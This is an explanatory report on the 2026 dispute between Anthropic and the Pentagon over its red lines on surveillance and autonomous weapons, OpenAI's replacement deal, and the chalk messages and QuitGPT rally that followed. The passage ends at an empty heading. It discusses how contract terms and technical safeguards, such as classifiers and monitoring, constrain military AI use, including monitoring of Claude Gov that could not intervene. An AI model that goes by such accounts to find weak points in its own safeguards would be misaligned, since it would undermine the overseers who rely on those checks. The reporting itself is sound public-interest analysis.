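# Street protests in San Francisco and London over OpenAI's Pentagon deal and AI, February–March 2026

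## What happened between the Pentagon, Anthropic and OpenAI in late February 2026?

Between 27 February and 3 March 2026, people protested outside the offices of leading AI companies in San Francisco and London. In San Francisco, protesters chalked messages outside Anthropic and OpenAI, and a few dozen people later rallied at OpenAI's headquarters. They were responding to an agreement by OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, to supply AI for the classified systems of the Pentagon, the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. In London, several hundred people marched past company offices at King's Cross. The organisers had planned that march weeks earlier and had wider demands, though some reports treated it as part of the same backlash.

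OpenAI's deal came at the end of a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, a rival company whose founders had left OpenAI over safety. The dispute was over whether a company that sells an AI model to the military may forbid lawful uses of it.

### The two red lines

US intelligence and defence agencies had been using Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024, according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California in a lawsuit Anthropic later brought. From March 2025 they had a special version called Claude Gov. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic was then the only large commercial AI company with models approved for Pentagon use, through a partnership with the data-analysis contractor Palantir, as Goldman (2026) reported in *OpenAI strikes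 a deal with the Pentagon*. Military and intelligence staff used Claude for tasks including intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations.

Anthropic's terms for this work had always ruled out two uses, which came to be called its red lines. One was mass domestic surveillance, meaning large-scale monitoring of people inside the United States by their own government. The other was fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision. Both limits were only contractual, since Anthropic could not see what the Pentagon typed into Claude and had no technical way to block a forbidden use. The Pentagon's own security agency vetted the company for 18 months and cleared it for Top Secret work while the limits were in force, so the Pentagon does not seem to have considered the limits a danger at the time.

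The dispute began in autumn 2025, during talks about putting Claude on GenAI.mil, an internal military platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses" (officials also said "all lawful purposes"). On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth required such a clause in all Pentagon contracts for AI services. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two red lines. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, and Under Secretary Emil Michael exchanged emails and draft wording from early December until 4 March, several days after the public break.

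Amodei gave different reasons for the two limits. On surveillance, he argued that the law had fallen behind the technology. Under current law, he wrote in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), the government can buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. Each record is fairly harmless by itself, but a capable model can combine millions of them into a picture of anybody's life. A promise to stay within the law would therefore not rule out the surveillance he was worried about. His objection to weapons was mostly about reliability. He allowed that fully autonomous weapons "may prove critical for our national defense", but said that today's models could not be trusted to run them. He offered to work with the Pentagon on improving their reliability, but the Pentagon had not accepted.

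The Pentagon objected to a supplier holding any veto at all. Officials said that legality was their own responsibility as the user, and Hegseth reportedly compared Anthropic's terms to a rule against flying a particular aircraft on a particular mission. Michael later told the court that, at a meeting on 4 December, Anthropic's leaders had said the Pentagon would have to telephone the company in real time to get an exception to a red line. The judge, however, found no evidence that Anthropic had asked for any say over operations beyond the usage policy.

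### From ultimatum to designation

On Tuesday 24 February, Amodei met Hegseth, who praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's worries "understandable", then gave the company until Friday afternoon to accept "all lawful uses". The court order puts the deadline at 5:00 p.m.; Platformer's *The authoritarian AI crisis has arrived*, a technology newsletter column written that week, gives 5:01 p.m., as do most retellings. Angelo (2026), in *Hegseth issues an ultimatum to ‘woke AI’ startup Anthropic*, put the money at stake at $200 million. Besides the loss of a contract, Hegseth threatened to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, the Pentagon's label for a supplier it considers a security danger, and cut it off from other agencies and the military's business partners. Alternatively, he said he might invoke the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law, to compel Anthropic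 to supply Claude without the restrictions.

Amodei refused on Thursday 26 February, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience accede to their request". He also pointed out that the two threats contradicted each other, since one treated Claude as a security risk and the other as essential to national security. He said Anthropic would help with the changeover if the Pentagon preferred another supplier.

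At 3:47 p.m. on Friday 27 February, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump posted an order on Truth Social directing every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology at once, with a six-month phase-out for the Pentagon and others that relied on it. A little over an hour later, close to the deadline, Hegseth announced on X that he was directing the Pentagon to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk. He also wrote that, effective immediately, no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic", which went well beyond taking Claude off military computers.

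Hegseth announced the designation on social media, and the formal notice came later. Anthropic said the same day, in *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* (2026), that it had heard nothing directly from the Pentagon or the White House about the state of the negotiations. The statute the Pentagon later cited requires a written determination and notice to committees of Congress before the secretary may exclude a supplier. Hegseth signed that determination on 3 March. His letter reached Anthropic on 4 March, and Amodei made it public on 5 March in *Where things stand with the Department of War* (2026). By then the San Francisco and London protests were over, so during them the public knew of the designation only as an announcement by Hegseth.

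The letter was also much narrower than the post. It shut Anthropic out of procurement for national security systems, and on Amodei's reading it left contractors free to use Claude for anything unconnected with their Pentagon work. On the morning of 4 March, after the designation was complete, Michael still emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract and wrote "I think we are very close here". The California judge relied on that email, among other evidence, when she ruled in August that this designation was unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism. By late November 2026, Anthropic was asking the full federal appeals court in Washington to rehear a 2–1 decision that had upheld a parallel designation under a different statute, as Morse (2026) reported in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*.

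### OpenAI's agreement

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told staff at a company meeting on the Friday afternoon, just after Trump's post, that an agreement with the Pentagon was taking shape. According to Goldman, he said the government would let OpenAI build its own safeguards, would not force a model to do a task it refused, and was willing to write OpenAI's red lines into the contract. A few hours later he announced on X that the two sides had a deal.

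Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI strikes deal with Pentagon following Claude blacklisting* places the announcement "late Friday night" but gives no hour. London is five hours ahead of Washington at that time of year and eight ahead of San Francisco, so the news reached Britain in the early hours of Saturday 28 February. The London march set off around noon that day, which left participants at most a morning to read about the deal and take it in.

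The deal looked bad because OpenAI took the work within hours of its rival's expulsion, and worse because Altman had spoken up for Anthropic's stand earlier in the week. Many OpenAI employees had also signed an open letter supporting that stand. In a question-and-answer session on X on Saturday night, which Kahn (2026) covered in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman defends decision to strike Pentagon deal*, Altman conceded that the deal "was definitely rushed, and the optics don't look good". He said he had wanted to calm a fight that could hurt the whole industry. He called the designation of Anthropic "a very bad decision", and OpenAI said it had asked the Pentagon to offer every AI company the same terms. Altman also said he was surprised at how many critics would rather trust unelected technology executives with these decisions than a government answerable to Congress and voters.

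On Saturday, OpenAI set out the terms in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), which listed three red lines. Two were roughly the same as Anthropic's, barring mass domestic surveillance and the use of OpenAI's technology to direct autonomous weapons. The third ruled out high-stakes automated decisions, such as a "social credit" system that scores citizens. OpenAI claimed that the agreement had "more guardrails than any previous agreement for classified AI deployments, including Anthropic's".

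Yet the contract allowed the Pentagon to use the AI for "all lawful purposes", the phrase Anthropic had refused. OpenAI addressed this by naming particular laws and policies in the text. On surveillance, the published extract required the handling of private information to comply with the Fourth Amendment, which restricts searches and seizures, and with the main intelligence statutes. It ruled out "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information "as consistent with these authorities". It also barred the AI from independently directing weapons "in any case where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control", and cited a January 2023 Pentagon directive that requires testing of autonomous systems before use.

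OpenAI also described practical safeguards outside the quoted clauses. Its models would run only in the cloud, not on "edge" devices, which can include aircraft and drones. OpenAI argued that fully autonomous weapons would need models installed on such devices. The company would keep control of its safety software, including classifiers, programs that screen requests and can block them. OpenAI engineers and safety researchers with security clearance would also be involved.

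### Why critics doubted the wording

A contract clause that tells a government to obey the law gives the supplier something it can enforce, since OpenAI could terminate the agreement if the Pentagon broke it. But the clause forbids nothing that the law permits. Platformer had made this objection to "all lawful use" before OpenAI signed anything: no statute deals with autonomous weapons and no regulation sets standards for surveillance with AI, so the phrase "becomes permission to do almost anything". (The column's author discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic.)

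The weapons clause was also weak because it relied partly on the Pentagon's own policy. Charles Bullock, a senior fellow at the Institute for Law & AI, pointed out that the Pentagon can change its policies whenever it wants, and that nothing in the published language required it to keep the current ones. OpenAI replied that the contract refers to the laws and policies "as they exist today", so later changes would not loosen it. Katrina Mulligan, its head of national security partnerships, said the same in the session on X. The extract does not clearly support this. The testing directive is dated, but the sentence about human control is not, and it most naturally means whatever policy requires at the time. A clause elsewhere in the contract may settle the point in OpenAI's favour.

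Bullock had a higher opinion of the surveillance language, which seemed to him to hold the Pentagon to existing interpretations of existing law. But existing law was what had worried Amodei, and a contract tied to it leaves open the gap that lets agencies buy location and browsing data. People believe the Defense Intelligence Agency has already bought such data. Mulligan said OpenAI could not "protect against a government agency buying commercially available datasets", though the contract did prohibit mass domestic surveillance. That term has no settled definition, so much depended on who would interpret it. On 2 March OpenAI published additional wording that dealt with purchased data.

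One of the doubters was Leo Gao, an OpenAI researcher who works on keeping powerful models in line with human intentions. He wrote publicly that the company had accepted use for "all lawful purposes" and then added "window dressing" to suggest further limits.

OpenAI's stronger reply was that critics were focusing on the contract and overlooking the technical safeguards. Boaz Barak, who works on AI safety there, thought Anthropic had "unrealistic expectations for the contract stuff", because any supplier depends somewhat on how the Pentagon interprets the terms. Mulligan argued that Anthropic had been relying mainly on usage policies, with some of the normal safeguards reduced or removed in its military models. The court record later supported much of this. Claude Gov's monitoring could not intervene in what the model did, and Anthropic had no access to the risk scores the monitoring recorded.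 Software that refuses a forbidden request is a better safeguard than a written prohibition, provided that the software works and the company keeps control of it.

Outsiders could not check that in the first days of March. OpenAI described the technical safeguards in its own words and published only a short extract of the contract, saying that government rules for classified systems prevented it from releasing the rest. Bullock thought nobody could say how firm the limits were without reading the whole document.

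## What was chalked outside Anthropic and OpenAI, and by whom?

People in San Francisco first took the dispute to the streets by chalking messages of thanks to Anthropic. On the morning of Friday 27 February, before OpenAI had announced any deal, the venture capitalist Roy E. Bahat posted a video on X of messages covering the pavement outside Anthropic's headquarters at 500 Howard Street. By that evening people were also chalking messages outside OpenAI, and these were much less friendly.

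### Thanks at Howard Street

The chalking outside Anthropic wrapped around the block, according to Mission Local (2026), a San Francisco news site. It included several American flags and dozens of thank-yous and "We love you" messages. Other messages read "Thank you for defending our freedoms", "Have courage" and "God loves Anthropic". One person quoted Nelson Mandela on courage as a triumph over fear. *California Residents Write Thank-You Messages Outside Anthropic Office* (Tahleel, 2026) quotes two more messages from Bahat's video: "You Give Us Courage" and "Have Courage, Keep Going".

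Hardly any of these messages were about policy. The only recorded one about the dispute itself was "No mass surveillance is so obvious", which may be incomplete because the writing continues past the edge of the published image.

By early afternoon only faint outlines of the chalk remained, which Mission Local's reporter photographed. The people who wrote the messages in Bahat's morning video were responding to Amodei's refusal on Thursday, not to Anthropic's loss of government work. Trump's order came later, at 12:47 p.m. San Francisco time.

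### The red line around OpenAI

OpenAI's headquarters are on Third Street in Mission Bay, south of downtown. Chalk seemed to appear there shortly after Altman announced the Pentagon deal on Friday evening, according to a second article by Mission Local (2026). *Tech backlash grows as OpenAI faces protest over military AI ties* (2026), by the photo agency Snappr News, dates the first messages to the following evening, Saturday 28 February.

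The chalking more likely started on Friday. Snappr News also wrote that the chalk appeared "almost immediately" after OpenAI stepped in, which does not fit a full day's gap. Both accounts could be partly right if people began on Friday night and came back on Saturday, but neither describes two rounds of chalking.

The messages again went around the building, and again there were American flags. They included "Take a stand for civil liberty" and "History is watching". Mission Local recorded "Don't help the government spy on Americans". Snappr News has the same sentence with "Please" in front, so there may have been two versions, or Mission Local may have shortened one. Snappr News also recorded "OpenAI is nothing without its values", which looks like a play on "OpenAI is nothing without its people", a message many of the company's staff posted in November 2023 after the board dismissed Altman.

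Video appeared to show a line of red chalk running around the entire building. Mission Local took it as a reference to the "red line" against using AI for purposes such as mass surveillance or killing. Altman had already told OpenAI staff in a memo on Thursday that the company shared Anthropic's red lines, and on Friday night he said that the Pentagon had agreed to them.

Several messages mentioned George Orwell or his novel *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. A photograph dated 28 February shows the words "OpenAI Should Lead" and "Orwell Warned Us". In the novel, the government watches people through screens in their homes, and they can never tell when anyone is watching. Orwell is often cited in arguments about surveillance, and he suited this one fairly well because Amodei's worry was about surveillance of everybody at once.

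"Do no evil" was a reference to Google's former motto, "Don't be evil". Google had promised to behave better than an ordinary business, and critics have since accused it of forgetting that promise. OpenAI was open to the same charge because it started in 2015 as a non-profit research laboratory meant to benefit humanity.

### What the writers wanted

"Show the contract" was the most concrete demand, and its meaning depends on when someone wrote it. On Friday evening the public had only Altman's posts and no contract language, so a writer then would have been asking to see any of the terms. OpenAI published its extract on Saturday, so a writer that evening could have read it and been asking for the rest. The earlier date seems more likely, for the reasons above.

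Two of the three messages that CNN reported on Monday 2 March were questions about the limits. Gold quoted them in *Some OpenAI staff are fuming about its Pentagon deal* as "Where are your redlines?" and "What are the safeguards?" OpenAI had answered both on Saturday, and we can't tell from the messages whether the writers had not seen those answers or were not persuaded by them.

The third message, "You must speak up", was probably meant for OpenAI's employees, because the company had been making frequent public statements since Friday and staff arriving for work on Monday morning were the people most certain to walk over the words. Gold found that many inside the building shared some of the writers' feelings. Farrell (2026), in *Pentagon deal sparks protest outside of OpenAI HQ in San Francisco*, reported for the public radio station KALW that more than 900 employees of OpenAI and Google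 had signed the open letter against the Pentagon's demands. "Have courage. Do the right thing", which Snappr News photographed, also makes most sense as an appeal to individuals who might take a risk.

The messages at OpenAI were mainly about surveillance. The other half of the dispute was about autonomous weapons, but none of the messages quoted from 27 February to 2 March mentions them directly, unless one counts the red line. Local News Matters (2026), a Bay Area news site, recorded "No killer robots" later, at the rally on 3 March. Reporters quoted only a small selection of the messages, so somebody may well have written about weapons earlier. Still, the quoted slogans suggest that people first came out with chalk over the idea of the government spying on Americans.

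### The tone at the two offices

Kahn said on Monday that graffiti attacked OpenAI's decision, while the graffiti outside Anthropic "largely praised" that company's. This is right about which side the writers were on, but "attacked" is a little strong for the wording. Most of the quoted messages at OpenAI were requests, questions or appeals to conscience, and even "OpenAI Should Lead" implies that the company was worth having in the lead. The harshest, "History is watching", is a warning, and nobody recorded an insult or a call to stop using ChatGPT.

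Both sets of messages came with American flags, which presented opposition to the Pentagon's terms as patriotic at a time when the president was calling Anthropic a "radical left, woke company". Both also used the word "courage". People at Howard Street praised Anthropic for its courage and urged it to continue, while people in Mission Bay asked OpenAI to find courage.

No outlet quoted a critical message outside Anthropic. This is slightly surprising because Anthropic was also a military supplier, so people who opposed all military use of AI had grounds to criticize both companies. Those who chalked at Howard Street either did not hold that view or did not express it that morning.

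### Were Monday's messages new?

The evidence does not settle whether people had added to the weekend's chalk by Monday. None of Monday's three phrases appears in accounts of the weekend's chalk, which suggests that they had. But the writing covered the pavement around a large building and each reporter quoted only a handful of lines, so two reporters could easily have quoted different lines from the same chalk.

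Kahn's article went online at 8:46 a.m. San Francisco time on Monday and described the pavement as covered in chalk. The chalk must therefore have been there by early that morning and was probably left from the weekend, but Kahn quoted none of it. Gold did not say when the three messages were written. Fortune (2026) mentioned critical chalk messages again on 3 March, without quoting or dating them.

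If someone had cleaned the pavement in between, anything visible on Monday would have to be new, but it is unclear whether anyone did. Mission Local described a photograph of city workers resting in a truck while people wrote on the ground nearby. It wrote that the workers were "presumably" there to wash the chalk away, but did not report that they had done so. At Howard Street, somebody removed the chalk within hours. Mission Local did not say who, and it could have been the city, the building's managers or Anthropic.

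### Who wrote them

No one is known to have claimed responsibility for the chalk messages. Mission Local wrote that it was "unclear" who was behind those at Anthropic, where no one wanted to comment. Its second article called the writers at both offices "unknown San Franciscans". Snappr News described the early chalk at OpenAI as "anonymous".

Gold attributed Monday's messages to "activists", citing social media and news reports. This attribution is weakly supported, because she named no person or group and the local coverage of the weekend's chalk had not identified anyone either. By "activists" she may have meant only people who write political messages on a pavement. Tahleel instead called the chalk at Anthropic a "spontaneous" gesture by locals. She quoted nobody who had taken part, so this is also a guess, though a reasonable one.

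A photograph shows city workers watching several people write outside OpenAI. The people writing made no great effort to hide, with a truck parked nearby and an X user, Aella_Girl, taking pictures. Snappr News described people working in silence, without megaphones or chants. Neither Aella_Girl nor Bahat is reported to have written anything.

It is unclear whether the same people chalked outside both offices. Mission Local joked that the "chalk warriors" were "back" on Friday evening, which implies a single group. The flags and shared vocabulary fit a single group and imitation equally well, since Bahat's video had been on X since the morning. The line about OpenAI being nothing without its values suggests that its writer knew the company's recent history, as many people in San Francisco do.

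QuitGPT, the campaign to boycott ChatGPT that called the rally on 3 March, is the obvious candidate for an organiser, but the chalked messages make its involvement less likely. None of those quoted from before the rally includes the campaign's name or its central demand, and a group recruiting for a boycott would have had good reason to write its name on the ground. Its supporters could still have chalked messages on their own account. Snappr News wrote that the anonymous writing "escalated into" the rally, which could suggest that one group was behind both, but it offered no evidence of a link beyond the order of events.

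A commenter on Mission Local's article asked whether the chalk was guerrilla marketing. Anthropic gained from the attention, but no reporting indicates that the company or anyone working for it was involved in the messages. A few people could have chalked a long stretch of pavement in an evening with little planning, and probably only the red line required coordination.

### No rally until Tuesday

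The chalking of 27 February to 2 March and the organised rally outside OpenAI were separate events, although some accounts treat them as one. Farrell, writing on Tuesday 3 March, announced the rally for 4 to 6 p.m. "today". Local News Matters reported that it took place that evening, and Snappr News gives the same date. Platformer's *Inside the backlash to the AI war machine*, whose reporter was there, also dates it to that Tuesday.

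None of them mentions a gathering on Monday 2 March. Gold described the chalk that morning but reported no crowd. Anyone who dates the rally to 2 March is therefore most likely confusing it with the chalk, or with the contract changes that Altman announced that night.

Protesters also chalked during the rally, so some photographs are hard to date. Snappr News put 96 pictures from the whole episode into one gallery, and its caption for "Have courage. Do the right thing" has no date. The caption describes silence, which does not match Tuesday's rally, where protesters chanted through a megaphone. Mission Local had also already recorded "do the right thing" among the weekend's messages. On Tuesday, protesters both chanted and chalked "Quit your job!", a much stronger demand on OpenAI's staff than speaking up.

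## Who rallied outside OpenAI on 3 March, and what did they want?

QuitGPT, the campaign that called the rally, began as a protest against a political donation and later took up the Pentagon deal. In September 2025 OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna gave $25 million to MAGA Inc., a political committee that supports President Trump and, as a super PAC, may raise and spend unlimited sums. The donation became public early in 2026. A loose coalition of activists and digital organisers then started the campaign, according to TechRadar's *The 'QuitGPT' movement is targeting ChatGPT with a boycott*.

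### From a donation to the Pentagon deal

QuitGPT's organisers described the campaign's origins in *Raving Against the Machine*, an interview by Psst.org, a nonprofit that helps technology workers disclose information safely. They had expected the donation to be a huge story. When they complained about it to friends, everyone they told was willing to switch to another chatbot. By their own account, their first Instagram post got 20 million views, and they then put much of their effort into social media. They credited the campaign's growth partly to a rule from the Dutch historian Rutger Bregman that the best boycotts are "narrow, and they are easy". Bregman himself promoted the QuitGPT boycott in the Irish Examiner's *Quit ChatGPT now, your subscription is bankrolling authoritarianism*, where he said it takes ten seconds.

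On its website in February, QuitGPT described its organisers as "democracy activists" who feared that AI companies were helping authoritarianism to rise in the United States. Some had spoken publicly and others stayed anonymous. The page listed many complaints about OpenAI but had nothing about the military. The complaints included the use of OpenAI's technology to screen job applicants for the immigration agency ICE, chatbot users losing touch with reality, planned advertisements and the environmental cost of data centres. The organisers set one condition for ending the boycott, that OpenAI's executives stop all donations to Trump, Republicans and "their Big Tech SuperPAC".

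QuitGPT overstated some of its claims about money. It called OpenAI's executives "Trump's biggest donors", which was true only of MAGA Inc.'s latest filing, and it conceded on the same page that Crypto.com had given more over the whole of 2025. It also named OpenAI as the top spender behind Leading the Future, a super PAC that opposes AI regulation. Everything PR's *Does ChatGPT Donate to Trump?* (2026) reported from election filings that the Brockmans gave that group another $25 million. (Ethical Consumer's *ChatGPT* credits Brockman with half of the group's $100 million, which may include money he had promised but not yet paid.) These were personal gifts, and OpenAI itself has not given to super PACs, so the link between a ChatGPT subscription and Trump's fundraising was less direct than the slogans implied.

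The Pentagon deal gave QuitGPT a second cause. *'Cancel ChatGPT'* (Farrant, 2026) quotes at length from a new statement that was on the group's website by Monday 2 March. In it, QuitGPT accused Altman of having "swooped in" to accept a "corrupt deal" that let the Pentagon use OpenAI's technology for any lawful purpose, "including killer robots and mass surveillance". The site's heading was now *QuitGPT*, followed by "ChatGPT takes Trump's killer robot deal". OpenAI denied this, and QuitGPT presented as fact what more careful critics had called a risk in the deal's wording.

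QuitGPT went online several weeks before the deal, but because it became famous that weekend, some people thought the deal had prompted it. Common Dreams, a progressive news site, wrongly reported that the campaign "went online shortly after Altman's announcement".

In the Psst.org interview after the rally, the organisers demanded that OpenAI's executives commit to stopping all donations to Trump and to technology super PACs, and that OpenAI refuse to let anyone use its AI for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous weapons. The boycott would end only once both demands were "met and verified". OpenAI said it already refused the uses named in the second demand, so the disagreement there was mostly about proof. The first demand was easier to check, since large donations to super PACs appear in public filings, but only the executives could agree to it.

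The organisers also insisted that "we are not an anti-AI movement", and their advice to users fits this. They recommended smaller services that they considered more private, such as Confer, Alpine and Lumo, as well as Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude, but warned against Elon Musk's Grok. They kept the same advice after the Pentagon deal, even though Google had its own Pentagon contract and Anthropic had been trying to keep one. A user who left ChatGPT over military work could therefore easily end up paying another military supplier.

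### On the pavement

The rally was scheduled for two hours that included the end of the working day for many OpenAI staff. Platformer called it "spur-of-the-moment", which is fair because QuitGPT organised it within a few days of the deal, although the group had announced the date by Monday.

Protesters chanted "1, 2, 3, 4, we don't want a robot war!" and "5, 6, 7, 8, no AI surveillance state!" Local News Matters (2026) reported that they held signs reading "QuitGPT" and "Sam Altman is watching you". One sign had an AI-generated picture of Altman and Defense Secretary Hegseth posing with the Terminator. People chalked "Technology in service of humanity, not war" on the pavement, and one protester wrote "No more AI", which went further than the organisers did. Several others collected signatures for a California ballot measure to tax billionaires.

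Security guards kept the crowd off OpenAI's property. Employees looked down from a second-floor gym, according to Snappr News. Platformer's reporter saw a handful of people he took for staff walk in and out, "studiously avoiding eye contact".

The protesters aimed their call of "Quit your job!" at those employees, and Platformer reported that people throughout the crowd felt OpenAI's staff were complicit in something bad. QuitGPT's organisers made a slightly different case, telling Psst.org that workers have "immense power to change policy from within", a power they mostly give up by resigning. But the organisers also said that people in the industry had thanked them and talked of leaving to join the campaign, so they may not have had a firm view on whether employees should stay or resign.

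One organiser at the rally wore a cardboard robot mask and called himself "The Last Friendly Robot". He told Platformer that he had worked in technology and knew people at the big AI companies. He said only "the Epstein class" wanted mass surveillance, apparently meaning billionaires who guard their own privacy. Weapons that could kill "with no conscience, and no human in the loop" disturbed him even more. He thought the contract betrayed the goal that had brought people like him to Silicon Valley, to "build tech that makes people free".

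He is probably also the 26-year-old Oakland technology worker in a cardboard robot mask whom the San Francisco Standard interviewed. Landymore, in *The Rage at OpenAI Has Grown So Immense*, quoted that man as saying "I never go to protests" and "We're not normally political people." If they are the same person, at least one of the rally's organisers was new to protesting.

### Objections to the contract

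Rachel Zubrin criticized the Pentagon contract most directly, telling Local News Matters that it was "absolutely unforgivable" and that nothing was left but to rally people to hold OpenAI accountable. She objected to both the surveillance and what she called the future of warfare, and said she did not want "big brother" watching everyone all the time.

Niki Dupuis, who lives in San Francisco, had a narrower complaint, close to what the lawyers were saying. Altman had announced extra contract wording the night before, but Dupuis still had not seen anything to show that OpenAI was setting its red lines "as strict as Anthropic was". "I don't personally feel confident about it yet," Dupuis said.

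Better wording would probably not have satisfied Perrin Milliken, who works at a climate nonprofit. When Farrell spoke to her after Altman's announcement but before the rally, she answered that "actions always speak louder than words". She thought the government should not have such information about people at all, and it frightened her that so few people would hold so much power over it. At the rally she told Platformer that it was "scary how quickly they were fine with whatever the government wanted". Other protesters also talked more about trust than about the deal's wording, saying in the BBC's video report *Protesters rally in San Francisco against OpenAI deal with Pentagon* that they did not "trust the people at the top".

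River Bellamy, a software engineer, was angriest about what had happened to Anthropic. He called Hegseth's retaliation "third-world dictator behavior" and said that "people have the right to say no to a contract". He considered OpenAI complicit because it had taken the work. Many protesters told Platformer that they saw OpenAI's acceptance of the contract as a betrayal, even though the company had publicly objected to the designation. No amendment could have met this objection, which would have applied even if OpenAI's terms had been identical to Anthropic's.

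### Water, billionaires and extinction

The protesters also had complaints that had little to do with the Pentagon. This was the main point of Business Insider's *I was at a QuitGPT protest*, which described a small group with "a list of concerns" besides the deal.

Milliken also criticised data centres. Business Insider quoted her, in a passage that Landymore repeated, as saying that AI was taking water from communities, polluting them and raising their electricity bills: "They're not even paying for it — we are." She also told Platformer about data centres, and said she had not been following the Pentagon dispute closely. KALW, by contrast, presented her as worried about privacy. Both accounts were accurate, but the difference between them is a reason not to sort the protesters too firmly into groups by the one quotation a reporter used.

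Her point about electricity is stronger than her point about water. Platformer noted that common figures for AI's water use are too high, sometimes by orders of magnitude, though data centres can strain supplies in dry areas. It considered the electricity problem real. Around this time, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and others signed a pledge at the White House to pay for new power generation for their data centres, but the pledge has no penalties and depends on local utilities and states to enforce it.

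Rick Girling, a retired teacher of economics and history, became concerned after reading *Empire of AI*, Karen Hao's critical history of OpenAI. "I hate billionaires," he said. His main complaint was that people with so much money tell everyone else what to do without being accountable. He connected this to the contract because he saw surveillance and autonomous weapons as another form of the same people's power. OpenAI's embrace of the military reminded him of Musk's takeover of Twitter, which he partly blamed for Trump's re-election. AI weapons worried him because "it's much easier to kill someone if you don't see them".

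Girling then pointed to the picture of Altman, Hegseth and the Terminator as an example of what he feared. When the reporter told him it was AI-generated, he laughed and said, "It looks so real!"

Megan Matson, who refuses to use any AI, told Business Insider that it destroys journalism, art and "the expression of our common humanity". David Krueger, a computer science professor, believes AI could cause human extinction. He told the other protesters that "it will kill everybody", or else take away everybody's power and lead to a slower death. Protesters also raised job losses and AI's effects on education and human relationships.

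Reporters named only about eight people and had reasons to pick those who said something striking, so it is impossible to tell how the crowd divided between these concerns. Platformer's reporter found that some protesters could recite small details of the contract, while others "had only seen a headline or two".

Most of the people he spoke to used AI regularly, even daily. Many had recently left ChatGPT, and Milliken had moved to Gemini because of the week's events. Several said they had no need to quit because they were already loyal to Claude. Girling was one of the few who did not use AI at all. This matches QuitGPT's description of itself fairly well, and it suggests that much of the crowd were dissatisfied OpenAI customers who did not object to AI itself.

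### How many came

SFGATE, a local news site, reported more than two dozen protesters, Platformer about three dozen and Business Insider 40 to 50. Photographers gave higher figures, with 50 to 75 from Snappr News and "around one hundred" in the caption to thomashunter.name's *SF OpenAI Pentagon Protest 01* (2026). Landymore wrote "some fifty", but he was drawing on Business Insider's report.

These all look like estimates by eye. People could come and go for two hours, so a count at one moment would be lower than a count of everyone who came. It is safe to conclude that a few dozen people were there at any one time. The best single guess is 40 to 50, which is in the middle of the range and comes from a reporter who was there to interview people. The figure of one hundred is hard to reconcile with the others unless it includes everyone who passed through.

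The crowd was much smaller than the campaign's online following. QuitGPT claimed that week that more than 2.5 million people had joined, but FOX 4's *Boycott movement against ChatGPT grows amid OpenAI's Pentagon deal* (2026) explained that this included anyone who had shared news of their boycott on social media. OpenAI had also seen a similar turnout before. Landymore recalled that dozens of activists had gathered near the entrance to its headquarters in February 2024, after it removed a ban on military uses from its policies and began working with the Pentagon. The organisers nonetheless told Psst.org that the 2026 rally was "a great success" that had shown how much people cared. The rally was weak evidence of public feeling, but it did get the campaign into national and international news.

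### Was it a coalition?

Krueger saw the variety of complaints as an opportunity. He told Platformer he wanted to form a "broad anti-AI coalition", and when the reporter asked what the protesters had in common, he answered, "Nobody has ever wanted killer robots." On this view, people worried about electricity bills and people worried about extinction can join in asking an AI company to stop, even if they disagree about why AI is dangerous.

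Platformer's reporter doubted that the protesters were a coalition. They all seemed to hate the idea of OpenAI normalising military AI, but beyond that "their politics were all over the place". He called the crowd "maybe the first draft" of a movement and doubted how effective such a movement could be against the industry's money, since political committees that favour AI had raised almost $200 million, more than double what groups favouring regulation had raised.

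He also answered Krueger's common theme, saying that the military does seem to want killer robots and that most AI companies had been eager to help. Even Anthropic had recently taken part in a Pentagon contest for swarms of autonomous drones, and Amodei had not ruled out such weapons for good. The protesters loyal to Claude were therefore backing a company that did not share their view of autonomous weapons, at least in the long run.

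The doubt seems right about a general movement, but a two-hour protest needs less agreement. People who disagree about nearly everything can still support a short list of demands like QuitGPT's. Bellamy, Girling and Zubrin could all have supported its demands for no mass surveillance and no autonomous weapons without agreeing about billionaires or data centres.

Krueger's version of the coalition is harder to build because he wanted it to be against AI. QuitGPT's organisers had rejected that label, and most of the people around him used AI every day. They might march with him against a weapons contract, but a demand to stop building more powerful models would apply to Claude as well as ChatGPT, and protesters who had just switched to Claude would have to decide whether they supported that demand.

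Some of them may have been open to it. Platformer's reporter saw people swap contact details as the rally ended, and they seemed to him to be having fun. Later in March, QuitGPT members joined a larger San Francisco march that started at Anthropic's headquarters and called for a pause in advanced AI development, according to Tech Newsday's *AI safety groups protest in San Francisco, demand development pause* (2026).

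## Did the San Francisco protests change OpenAI's contract?

The rally on Tuesday 3 March cannot have caused the change to OpenAI's contract, because Altman announced the change the evening before. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI’s Sam Altman Says Pentagon Deal Looked ‘Sloppy’* (2026) is time-stamped 2:58 a.m. UTC on 3 March, which was 6:58 p.m. on Monday in San Francisco, about 21 hours before the rally began.

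The chalk messages are a more plausible cause. People had been writing them outside OpenAI since Friday evening, before the company published any contract terms on Saturday and Altman took questions on X that night. QuitGPT had also announced its rally by Monday, so OpenAI may have known protesters were coming.

Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that OpenAI and the Pentagon had agreed on the new wording but had not formally signed it, so a large protest might still have affected whether they went through with it. Nothing suggests that the rally did. The wording on OpenAI's website matches the wording Axios saw.

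### What the amendment added

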